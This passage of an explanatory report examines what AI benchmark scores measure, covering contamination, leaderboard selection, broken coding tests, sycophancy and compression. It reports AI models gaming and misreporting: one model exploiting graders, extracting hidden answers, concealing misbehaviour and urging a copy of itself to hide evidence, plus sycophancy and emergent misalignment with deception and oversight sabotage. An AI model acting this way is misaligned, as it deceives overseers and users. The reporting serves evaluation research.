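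Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a similar analysis of the data behind its Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one number. The first factor was again general capability, but it explained only about half of the variation. Models that ranked high on a second factor, of borderline statistical significance, tended to be better at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and worse at vision and some advanced mathematics than their general capability would predict. The five highest-ranked models on this factor were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Part of the remaining variation therefore seems to depend on the developer. Epoch AI thinks the second factor reflects Anthropic's deliberate focus on agentic coding.

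A strong general factor could have two explanations. In the one Epoch AI calls "deep", a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" explanation, each ability requires separate work, but customers want all of them and developers with enough money improve them all at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, but we could expect general capability to carry over to a task no developer has worked on only if the deep explanation is right. Epoch AI regards the Claude factor as weak evidence for the contingent explanation and suggests testing the question with an unusual benchmark that models have not trained on. However, outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual.

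Comparing models of different ages also strengthens the general factor. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. It cautions that correlations are higher when the models were released years apart, because newer models are better at almost everything. The same effect made ordinary accuracy predict shifted accuracy across good and bad image classifiers but not among copies of one classifier. Very small samples can also mislead. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's matrix, a test of professional work and a test of web search have a correlation of 0.99, but it is based on five models.

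### What an accurate prediction leaves open

An error of 4 or 5 points is small compared with the difference between an old model and a new one, but buyers often care about differences smaller than the error. On SuperGPQA, for example, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol differ by 3.8 points.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos checked how often BenchPress puts two models in the right order on a benchmark. It correctly ordered 92.1% of pairs whose true scores were at least five points apart, and 83.8% of all pairs that were not tied. About 23% of the pairs were less than five points apart. Together, these figures imply that BenchPress correctly ordered only about 56% of the close pairs, which is little better than chance. This is a rough estimate because it treats the two published percentages as simple proportions of all the pairs, when they are medians across benchmarks.

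Even a perfect prediction would be a prediction of an average. Suppose that a sixth model, F, has the same science and maths scores as model E in the invented table. Completion gives both of them 65 on coding, and suppose that both do get exactly 65 of the 100 tasks right. Half of the tasks involve repairing a program and half involve writing a new one:

| Model | Repairing programs (of 50) | Writing programs (of 50) | Total |
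|---|---|---|---|
| E | 45 | 20 | 65 |
| F | 20 | 45 | 65 |

The prediction error is zero for both models, yet on at least 50 of the 100 tasks one succeeds and the other fails. A customer who only needs programs repaired would see a success rate of 90% with E and 40% with F. Score predictions can therefore be accurate despite the disagreements that Yang and Wang found among strong models.

The customer in this example has a different mix of tasks from the benchmark. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, analyse the case where the two mixes differ in difficulty. They place every item on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1, so a model's score depends on how the benchmark's items are spread along it. Two models that do equally well on easy questions will get similar scores on a benchmark made mostly of easy questions, even if one is much better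 at hard ones.

Sun and colleagues prove a limit on how misleading this can be. Let W be the average distance the benchmark's items would have to move along the difficulty scale to match the mix the user cares about. Let L be the fastest rate at which the gap between the two models changes with difficulty. The gap on the benchmark differs from the gap on the user's mix by at most L × W. If the gap changes steadily by 50 points from the easiest items to the hardest, and W is 0.1, the benchmark can be wrong about the gap by up to 5 points. Among 25 popular benchmarks, 10 were at least 0.1 away from an even spread of difficulty. An even spread is only a neutral default, and a particular user's tasks could be closer to the benchmark or further away.

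Published scores are also a selected sample. Most of the scores in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's matrix come from AI companies' own materials, and companies choose which results to publish. The matrix also leaves out any benchmark with scores for fewer than eight models, which excludes many new and specialised tests. Zeng and Papailiopoulos could measure BenchPress's error only on published scores that they had hidden, so its accuracy on those does not show how well it would predict the scores missing from the matrix.

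BenchPress also needs some models' scores on a benchmark before it can predict another model's, so it can't predict scores on a test that nobody has run. In an experiment on 23 well-covered benchmarks, the intervals that contained the true score 80% of the time were 32 points wide when five models' scores were known and 23 when 20 were known. A new kind of task might also depend on an ability that none of the existing benchmarks measures, and no amount of data from those benchmarks would reveal it.

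### Do safety scores follow capability?

In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's matrix, a suite of safety tests was the hardest benchmark to predict from a single other benchmark. Its scores had a correlation of 0.62 with those of its closest match, a coding test, compared with 0.97 for the typical benchmark. Other research suggests that only some safety measures correlate with general capability.

*Safetywashing* (2024) compared models' results on safety benchmarks with a capability score calculated from ordinary benchmarks. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability, including those for truthfulness and for resistance to a fixed set of adversarial inputs. Measures of bias, calibration and resistance to attacks that adapt to the model had fairly low correlations with capability. The correlations were negative for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for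 the risk of helping someone build weapons, so more capable models tended to score worse on both. The title refers to the danger that a company will present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

In a larger comparison published in September 2026, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks, and grouped the benchmarks by what their creators said they measured. Capability benchmarks from different groups, such as reasoning and knowledge, often ranked the models as similarly as benchmarks from the same group did, which fits a strong general factor. But safety benchmarks in the same group often ranked the models differently, so a good result on one bias or refusal benchmark may be a poor guide to the result on another with the same label.

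BBQ-accuracy, a bias measure, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks, so a model's score could improve simply because it reasons better. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ-accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models. They also found that benchmarks with the same format sometimes agreed more closely than benchmarks with the same subject, so some of the correlation between scores may come from how the tests are built.

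Safety scores also reflect more than one underlying factor. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. A single factor explained 47% of the variation in the models' estimated abilities, and three explained 77%. They interpret the three as refusal strictness, truthfulness, and the handling of harm that depends on context. The correlation between refusal strictness and truthfulness was 0.01, so a model's truthfulness is almost no help in predicting how strictly it refuses.

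Models that refused more of the harmful requests in two of the benchmarks also tended to refuse more harmless requests that merely looked harmful, with correlations of magnitude about 0.7. If an evaluator averages a test of harmful requests with a test of harmless ones, a strict model and a permissive model can get the same average score.

Correlations between benchmark scores can be unreliable when they are based on few models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, found a correlation of 0.85 between one safety metric and MMLU, a test of general knowledge, in its first nine models. With 20 models, the correlation was 0.16. The correlation between two agent-safety measures was −0.64 with seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but 0.02 with 18.

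The evidence on sycophancy is mixed. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compared each model's accuracy with its sycophancy across six languages. Some models were significantly more sycophantic in the languages where they were more accurate, but a second statistical analysis found only limited evidence of a consistent link. These results don't directly conflict with those of *Safetywashing*, which compared different models. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of Google's Gemini models, failures on sycophancy, truthfulness and refusal tended to occur together, but the correlations were only 0.32 to 0.40. The models' sycophancy also varied with the kind of request, so a model that firmly refuses to help with harmful acts may still flatter its users. On a scale from 1 to 5, sycophancy averaged 3.27 when users wanted flattery and 1.72 when they proposed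 something unethical.

Correlations across existing models can't show what a developer can change. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tested this more directly by comparing three ways of writing the example replies used in safety training, with the aim of reducing refusals of harmless requests. One of them gave the reasons for declining but left out the statement of refusal. None of the three consistently raised or lowered the models' results on six capability benchmarks. Developers can therefore change how a model handles refusals without clearly changing its capability scores.

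## What happens when models are chosen or trained for the score?

Developers usually know in advance which benchmarks they will report, and they watch the scores while they build a model. They use them to choose between versions, to decide what training data to add and sometimes to reward the model directly. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, warns that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. With benchmarks this can happen in four ways, which have different effects on the model:

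| What happens | Effect on the published score | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| A developer tests many versions and publishes the luckiest | Too high | None |
| The model trains on test items or close relatives of them | Too high, because the items are no longer new | It recalls those answers and may be no better at unfamiliar items |
| Training improves only the tested skill | Correct for that skill | It gets better at the skill, with unknown effects elsewhere |
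| The model exploits a weakness in the grader | Too high | It may do the same wherever a check is weak |

A published score can suffer from several of these at once, and a reader can't tell from the number which of them occurred.

### The luckiest of 20 checkpoints

Suppose that a developer saves 20 checkpoints, which are copies of a model from different points in its training, and that each has a true accuracy of 60%. The developer tests them all on 500 items and keeps the best. If their errors are independent, the standard error of each score is

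√(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) ≈ 0.022

or 2.2 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is

60 + 1.87 × 2.2 ≈ 64.1%

Its expected score on 500 new items is still 60%, because picking a checkpoint doesn't change how it behaves. If a rival model has a true accuracy of 62% but its developer tested only one checkpoint, a customer comparing the two models' scores would probably choose the worse one.

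The bias grows slowly with the number of candidate checkpoints, from about 2.5 points with five to 5.5 with 100, and it halves if the benchmark has four times as many items. It is also smaller when the checkpoints make the same mistakes, because shared luck gives none of them an advantage. If the κ between any two is 0.75, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − 0.75), halving it to about two points.

Real candidates usually differ in quality too. If their true accuracies also had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, the winner would score about 5.8 points above the average, and half of that lead would come from higher true accuracy. Testing the winner again on new items would show how much of its lead is real. But the developer also gets the winner's untested behaviour, which can differ widely between retrained copies of one model.

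### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. It turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model i a strength πᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

The resulting ranking is fair only if every published score is an ordinary estimate and not the best of several. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed two million of these contests, covering 243 models, and found that the Arena had let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4.

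Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model to see how much a company could gain from chance alone. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a gap of that size is unremarkable, but a company allowed to hide the lower score would still have gained four places. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

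The likely gain from testing many versions is less certain. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but they report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Several of them also work for Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena.

### Practising for one kind of question

Private testing also lets a company collect more questions from the Arena's users, because its models appear there more often. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. These questions help a company prepare models for the Arena, partly because users repeat them. Of the questions asked in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

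The researchers then measured what such data could do for a model. They fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters three times, keeping the amount of training the same and changing only how much of the data came from the Arena. They tested the results on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, where GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Llama-3.1-8B. They also ran MMLU, the test of general knowledge:

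| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The ArenaHard win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge, as measured by MMLU, slipped slightly. Anyone who took ArenaHard as a measure of overall quality would have seen a large improvement. The gain may still be real, since people who ask questions like those of Arena users might well prefer the third model, but some of it could come from a style of answer that GPT-4o favours.

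### New questions for an old test

When a model has trained on the test items themselves, researchers call the benchmark contaminated. The effect on the score is easy to estimate. If a model has memorised the answers to a share c of the items and would get a share a of the others right, then

score = c + (1 − c) × a

A model with a true accuracy of 60% that has memorised a fifth of a benchmark's items will score 68%. One way to detect the memorisation is to write new items of the same kind and see how far the score falls.

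*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) measured how much models had overfitted to GSM8k, a standard set of arithmetic word problems, by testing them on a new set, GSM1k. Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems, and in several model families nearly every version did worse. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8k's own problems tended to show larger drops, which suggests that they had seen the problems in training. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

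But a small drop doesn't prove that a model never saw the test. By the formula above, a model that could solve 95% of the problems anyway gains only one point from memorising a fifth of them. A steady score does show that the model can solve new problems of that kind, which is usually what a customer wants to know. The models in that comparison are long out of date, and published tests have had more time to get into the training data of newer ones.

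### Two audits of coding benchmarks

Coding benchmarks are especially exposed to contamination because their tasks come from public software projects. In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a description of a problem and the code before it was fixed, and hidden tests then check the model's solution. OpenAI selected the benchmark's 500 tasks in 2024, and in February 2026 it advised other developers to stop reporting scores on it.

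OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, one of which is that many of the tests are flawed. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and judged 59.4% of them seriously flawed. The most common defect was a test that rejected correct solutions because they differed from the original in some detail, such as a function's name. Other tests checked for features that the task description never mentioned. The reviewed tasks were the hardest for models, so the flaw rate for the whole benchmark is probably much lower. Still, at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed, and the best published score had reached 80.9%, so further progress would increasingly have required models to pass flawed tests.

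A model that remembers the original solution can pass such tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description did not clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the software release that introduced it. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task to find out what they remembered. For some tasks, all three reproduced the original solution or the exact wording of the description. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID. These examples show that the models had seen some of the tasks in training, but not how much of their scores came from memory.

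OpenAI recommended a newer and harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in place of the old one. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months of the benchmark's release. OpenAI then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, and human engineers judged 249 to be broken. In a separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, one programmer concluded that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable as written.

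The broken tasks distort scores in both directions. Some tests reject correct solutions, while others check so little that an incomplete repair passes. The engineers considered such weak checking the main defect in 9.4% of all tasks. A model that scores 80.3% has passed about 587 tasks, but even the lower count of broken tasks leaves only 531 sound ones. At least 56 of the model's passes therefore came on tasks where a pass is poor evidence of skill. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark. The company had found some models copying solutions from the projects' recorded histories instead of working them out.

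### When the model exploits the grader

A model can copy an answer during a test instead of remembering it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models independently, encountered this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software, sometimes by extracting hidden information about the tests or the expected answer.

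The measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour was the same in all three calculations. METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement, partly because the test has few long tasks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, so how a few attempts are treated can change the result greatly.

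The usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, can understate what a model can do, since a model that cheated might have solved the task honestly without the shortcut. Counting cheating as success overstates the model's ability for anyone whose own tasks have no such shortcut. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate may differ in ordinary use.

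Unlike a lucky checkpoint, a model that exploits graders has a habit that could matter outside the test. If a customer asks it to make a program pass its checks, it may satisfy the checks without fixing the program. METR reports that the model showed other undesirable tendencies, including concealing its misbehaviour. In an incident at OpenAI, METR says, it tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR tested a finished model, so its results don't show whether training for high scores taught the model to cheat. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

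### The update that flattered users

A deployed product can go wrong in the same way when its users are the graders. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

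OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released. The company trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes responses and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. The ratings combine several signals, such as whether a response is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal probably rewarded agreement, because people sometimes give a thumbs-up to a response because it agrees with them. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

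Before release, the update went through several kinds of evaluation:

| Evaluation | Result or coverage |
|---|---|
| Standard tests of mathematics, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |
| Safety tests that could block a release | Mostly about harm by malicious users |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some felt that the behaviour was "slightly off" |
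| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not included their work in its pre-release checks. The expert testers did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The company trusted the good numbers over the vague unease of a few people, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

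The user trial could not have caught the problem, because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. If training favours responses that people approve of, a trial that asks whether people approve will usually give a good result, even though someone who enjoys one flattering answer may be worse off after a month of them. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

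This is OpenAI's own account, and it calls its explanation of the cause an early assessment. It gives no measurements of sycophancy before and after the update, so outsiders can't check how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. Sycophancy, which OpenAI hadn't tested for, clearly got worse even though the features it did test looked good. OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and agreeing to block releases over behaviour problems even when the user trials look good.

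### Narrow training and unrelated behaviour

Sycophancy is at least closely related to the approval that OpenAI was rewarding, but training on one narrow task can also change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began giving malicious answers to ordinary questions. They called this emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect and found it in other fields. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice in one subject at a time, such as health, law or car maintenance, and asked each resulting model 44 questions that might bring out harmful behaviour. A model trained on bad advice about cars, when asked for quick ways to make money, suggested robbing a bank. Models trained on good advice in the same subjects showed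 no such change. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

Capability scores often fail to reveal the change. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 data sets known to cause emergent misalignment. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, using only questions from outside the subject of the training data. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, they define the shift as

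Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A behaviour that rises from 20% of responses to 60% has a shift of 0.5, because it has moved halfway to the worst possible rate. The table gives averages over the 13 data sets for five of the models. The capability column combines scores on science questions, arithmetic and following instructions, and the last column shows how much less often the model gave coherent answers.

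| Model | Average shift in bad behaviour | Change in capability (points) | Change in coherent answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Six of the eight models stayed within 1.7 points of their original capability scores. Llama-3.3-70B is the clearest case of a large change in conduct with almost no change in capability. A developer who checked Qwen3-8B only on the capability tests would have thought it had improved slightly, although it was behaving worse and often rambling. For Ministral-3-14B, some of the apparent misbehaviour may be due to lost competence. The near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B may come from its unusual architecture, since the fine-tuning method left much of it untouched.

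Models with the same misalignment score can also behave differently. Researchers commonly measure misalignment as the share of harmful answers to a set of eight questions. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates. In 68% of the pairs, the shift in at least one of the eight behaviours the study measured differed by more than 0.20. The models trained on insecure code averaged zero on the eight questions but had a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. The rate still tracked the total amount of change well, with a rank correlation of 0.84. The study trained each model only once per data set and relied on AI judges, so the individual figures are less reliable than the general pattern.

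A model's conduct has to be tested directly, because its description of itself can be wrong. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned one model on six harmful subjects and found that some versions gave harmful answers while describing themselves as aligned.

The training examples in these experiments were bad on purpose, so the results don't show that ordinary work on a benchmark makes models malicious. Even with bad examples, the effect has limits. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced the misalignment partly to stories about villains in the text that models first learn from. Fine-tuning on those human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers made from the same content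 did. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

In the experiment closest to benchmark optimisation, Wang and colleagues studied models that had learned to exploit the graders of real coding tasks. They found no broad misalignment, but they did find more deception and more sabotage of human oversight. Rewarding a model for passing tests that have loopholes may therefore cause harm beyond an inflated coding score.

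### When the skill is real

Working towards a benchmark can also make a model better at the skill the benchmark tests. The GSM1k results suggest that models learned some arithmetic this way, since the leading models kept their scores on new problems that they could not have memorised. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* reports that even the model families with the largest drops showed strong signs of mathematical reasoning that carried over to new problems. The results on the recreated CIFAR-10 test provide similar evidence for image classifiers.

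Other results are also consistent with real skill, though less directly. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was still about 11 hours when METR treated every detected cheat as a failure. SWE-bench Pro has too few broken tasks to account for a 57-point rise, although memorised solutions and copying could explain some of it.

How far such a skill transfers depends on how different the new inputs are. Memorised answers help only on the items themselves. Practice on Arena questions helped on other Arena questions but not on MMLU, and practice on arithmetic helped on new arithmetic problems. A rebuilt test measures this kind of transfer well because it changes only the items and keeps the same subject and grader. For the same reason, it can't detect changes in anything the original didn't grade. New arithmetic problems would not have exposed the sycophancy in GPT-4o, and Llama-3.3-70B kept nearly all of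 its capability while behaving worse on other questions.

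## How does comparing whole behaviour differ from matching a few features?

A benchmark score can stay the same or rise while something its grader doesn't measure gets worse. An evaluator can compare two models' outputs directly, without the grader, to check whether the models behave alike in every respect.

A feature is any rule φ(x, y) that turns an input x and an output y into a number. It might be the number of words in y, or 1 if y contains an apology and 0 if it doesn't. The grade on a benchmark item is also a feature, and the benchmark score is its average. Feature matching means judging two models to be alike because their averages on a few chosen features agree.

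Suppose that model A always writes 100 words, and model B writes 10 words half the time and 190 words the other half. Both average 100 words, but B's answers are always 90 words shorter or longer than A's. A second feature, the square of the length, distinguishes them because it averages 10,000 for A and 18,100 for B. But a model C that writes 55 words 80% of the time and 280 words 20% of the time has the same two averages as B, even though B and C never write answers of the same length. A third feature would distinguish B from C but still fail to distinguish other pairs. None of these features depends on which words the models use.

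Averaging over inputs causes a similar problem. A model that gives long answers to medical questions and short answers to legal ones can have the same mean answer length as a model that does the reverse. A full-behaviour comparison avoids both problems by comparing the models' whole distributions of outputs for each input separately.

### Extending the list of features

One way to get from feature matching to a full comparison is to keep adding features. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two models are on a whole list of them. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, define it as

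MMD = ‖average of φ for model P − average of φ for model Q‖²

Here φ is the list of features, and the double bars with the square mean that we square the gap on each feature and add up the results. The list can be far too long to write down, or even infinite. Statisticians get around this with a kernel k(y, y′), a measure of how similar two outputs are, which equals the sum of the products of their features. The formula then becomes

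MMD = E k(a, a′) + E k(b, b′) − 2 E k(a, b)

where E means the average, a and a′ are independent outputs from the first model, and b and b′ are independent outputs from the second. MMD is large when each model's outputs resemble one another more than they resemble the other model's outputs.

The simplest kernel is 1 when two outputs are identical and 0 otherwise. If we apply it to the lengths in the example, two of A's answers always match, two of B's match half the time, and an answer from A never matches one from B. The MMD is 1 + 0.5 − 0 = 1.5, although the MMD for mean length alone is zero. With this kernel, the MMD equals the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities that the models give to each output, so it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. A kernel with this property is called universal.

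The guarantee assumes unlimited samples. Two long texts are almost never identical, so in a small sample the simplest kernel is usually zero for every pair and the estimate is uninformative. Another universal kernel counts the substrings that two texts share, but it is slow to compute. Gao and colleagues preferred a Hamming kernel, which counts the positions where two texts have the same token (a word or part of a word).

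The Hamming kernel works well with few samples, but it isn't universal. It compares how often each token appears at each position and ignores how the tokens are combined. If one model writes "hot tea" half the time and "cold milk" the other half, and another model does the same with "hot milk" and "cold tea", their Hamming MMD is zero. Using the Hamming kernel is therefore still feature matching, though with about 6.4 million features for texts of 50 tokens and Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens.

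### Measures that use the probabilities

An evaluator who can run both models can read their probabilities directly and doesn't have to estimate anything from samples. Let pᵢ and qᵢ be the probabilities that the original and the copy give to output i for the same input. The two most common measures are

total variation = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

KL divergence = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

A third measure, the flip rate, is the share of inputs on which the two models have different top choices.

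Suppose an original model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a copy gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The total variation is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1 + 0) = 0.1, and the KL divergence is 0.5 × ln(1.25) + 0.3 × ln(0.75), or about 0.025. The copy's first two answers are now tied, so any larger shift in the same direction would make the second answer its most likely one.

Total variation runs from 0 to 1. If a grader marks each output between 0 and 1, the two models' scores can't differ by more than the average total variation between their output distributions. But a small difference on one measure doesn't imply a small total variation. Models A and B, for example, have the same mean length but a total variation of 1.

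But researchers usually measure total variation one token at a time, and small differences accumulate over a long answer. If total variation is 0.01 at every token, it could be as high as 0.63 (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) between complete 100-token answers.

KL divergence has no upper limit and is infinite if the copy gives zero probability to something the original might produce. For small changes, it grows roughly with the square of the change. If the copy had moved only half as far, to (0.45, 0.35, 0.2), total variation would be half as large, at 0.05, but KL divergence would be about a quarter as large, at about 0.006.

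### Compressed copies with the same accuracy

Compression provides the clearest experiment on all these measures. A large model is expensive to run, so developers make cheaper copies by storing its parameters with fewer bits (quantization) or setting some to zero (pruning). They want the copy to replace the original without anyone noticing, and they usually check this by comparing benchmark accuracy.

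*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families with their quantized copies, using six quantization schemes and seven benchmarks. Accuracy usually changed by no more than 2%, but up to 13.6% of the answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. This count excludes changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have raised it by 20% to 40% on multiple-choice tests.

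One of the six schemes, which stored the parameters in 8 bits and left the rest of the computation at 16, caused almost no flips. Its accuracy was similar to that of the schemes that changed many answers. Other ways of compressing a model gave similar results. When the researchers removed the last layers of a Llama 2 model one by one, flips rose steadily from the start, while accuracy barely changed.

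It seems odd that the gains and losses should nearly cancel. On a four-option test, most answers are right to begin with, and a wrong answer that changes has only about a one in three chance of landing on the right option. We might therefore expect far more losses than gains. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance with what they call the top margin, the gap between a model's probabilities for its best and second-best options. Compression disturbs the probabilities slightly, which is more likely to change an answer when the margin is small, and margins are smaller when the model is wrong. The table gives their results on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, for one 4-bit scheme:

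| Model | Average margin when right | Average margin when wrong | Right answers that changed | Wrong answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.715 | 0.493 | 12.8% | 19.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.720 | 0.435 | 8.7% | 16.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.758 | 0.434 | 5.0% | 13.2% |
| Yi 6B | 0.720 | 0.363 | 10.3% | 23.9% |
| Yi 34B | 0.824 | 0.469 | 6.0% | 19.4% |

Suppose the 70B model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. Compression changes 5% of those answers, so 30 become wrong. It also changes about 53 of the 400 wrong answers, and if 40% of these become right, the model gains 21 correct answers. Accuracy falls only from 60% to 59.1%, even though 51 answers have switched between right and wrong.

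Perplexity, another common check, has the same weakness. It measures how well a model predicts existing text, using the average logarithm of the probabilities the model gives to the words that actually come next. Suppose the original gives two successive words a probability of 0.25 each, and the copy gives them 0.5 and 0.125. Both models have a perplexity of 4, because the copy's gain on the first word cancels its loss on the second. KL divergence avoids this cancellation because the evaluator measures the difference at each word before averaging, and that difference is never negative.

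Dutta and colleagues argue that the flips matter because people use these models for much more than multiple-choice tests. They had GPT-4 grade the models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations, and the 70B model's score dropped from 7.43 out of 10 to 7.02 with the same 4-bit scheme. They also read the replies and found that the compressed copies ignored instructions more often. When asked to list only books published after 1980, the 4-bit copy included some from 1954. This evidence is weaker than the flip counts, because the researchers picked the examples themselves and the 13B model's score went up after compression, which they attribute to noise in GPT-4's grading. They accept that accuracy may be enough for someone whose task closely resembles the benchmark, and they describe flips as only a warning that the two models differ.

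### From divergence to changed decisions

Developers who publish compressed models often report KL divergence, but a figure like 0.05 can be hard to interpret. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) examined how such figures translate into changed decisions. The study covered 802 altered copies of 19 open models, which had between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. The nine kinds of alteration included quantization, pruning, removing layers and adding random noise.

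If the original and the copy each wrote their own text, one early difference could make all the later text differ too. Felicio avoided this by giving both models the same text, usually written by the original, and comparing their probabilities for the next token at every position. A flip here means that the two models have different most probable tokens, whether or not either token is right.

The flip rate was close to the total variation. The median ratio between them was 1.05, and for 95% of the copies the ratio was between 0.89 and 1.29. An average total variation of 0.03 therefore implies that about 3% of the model's token choices have changed.

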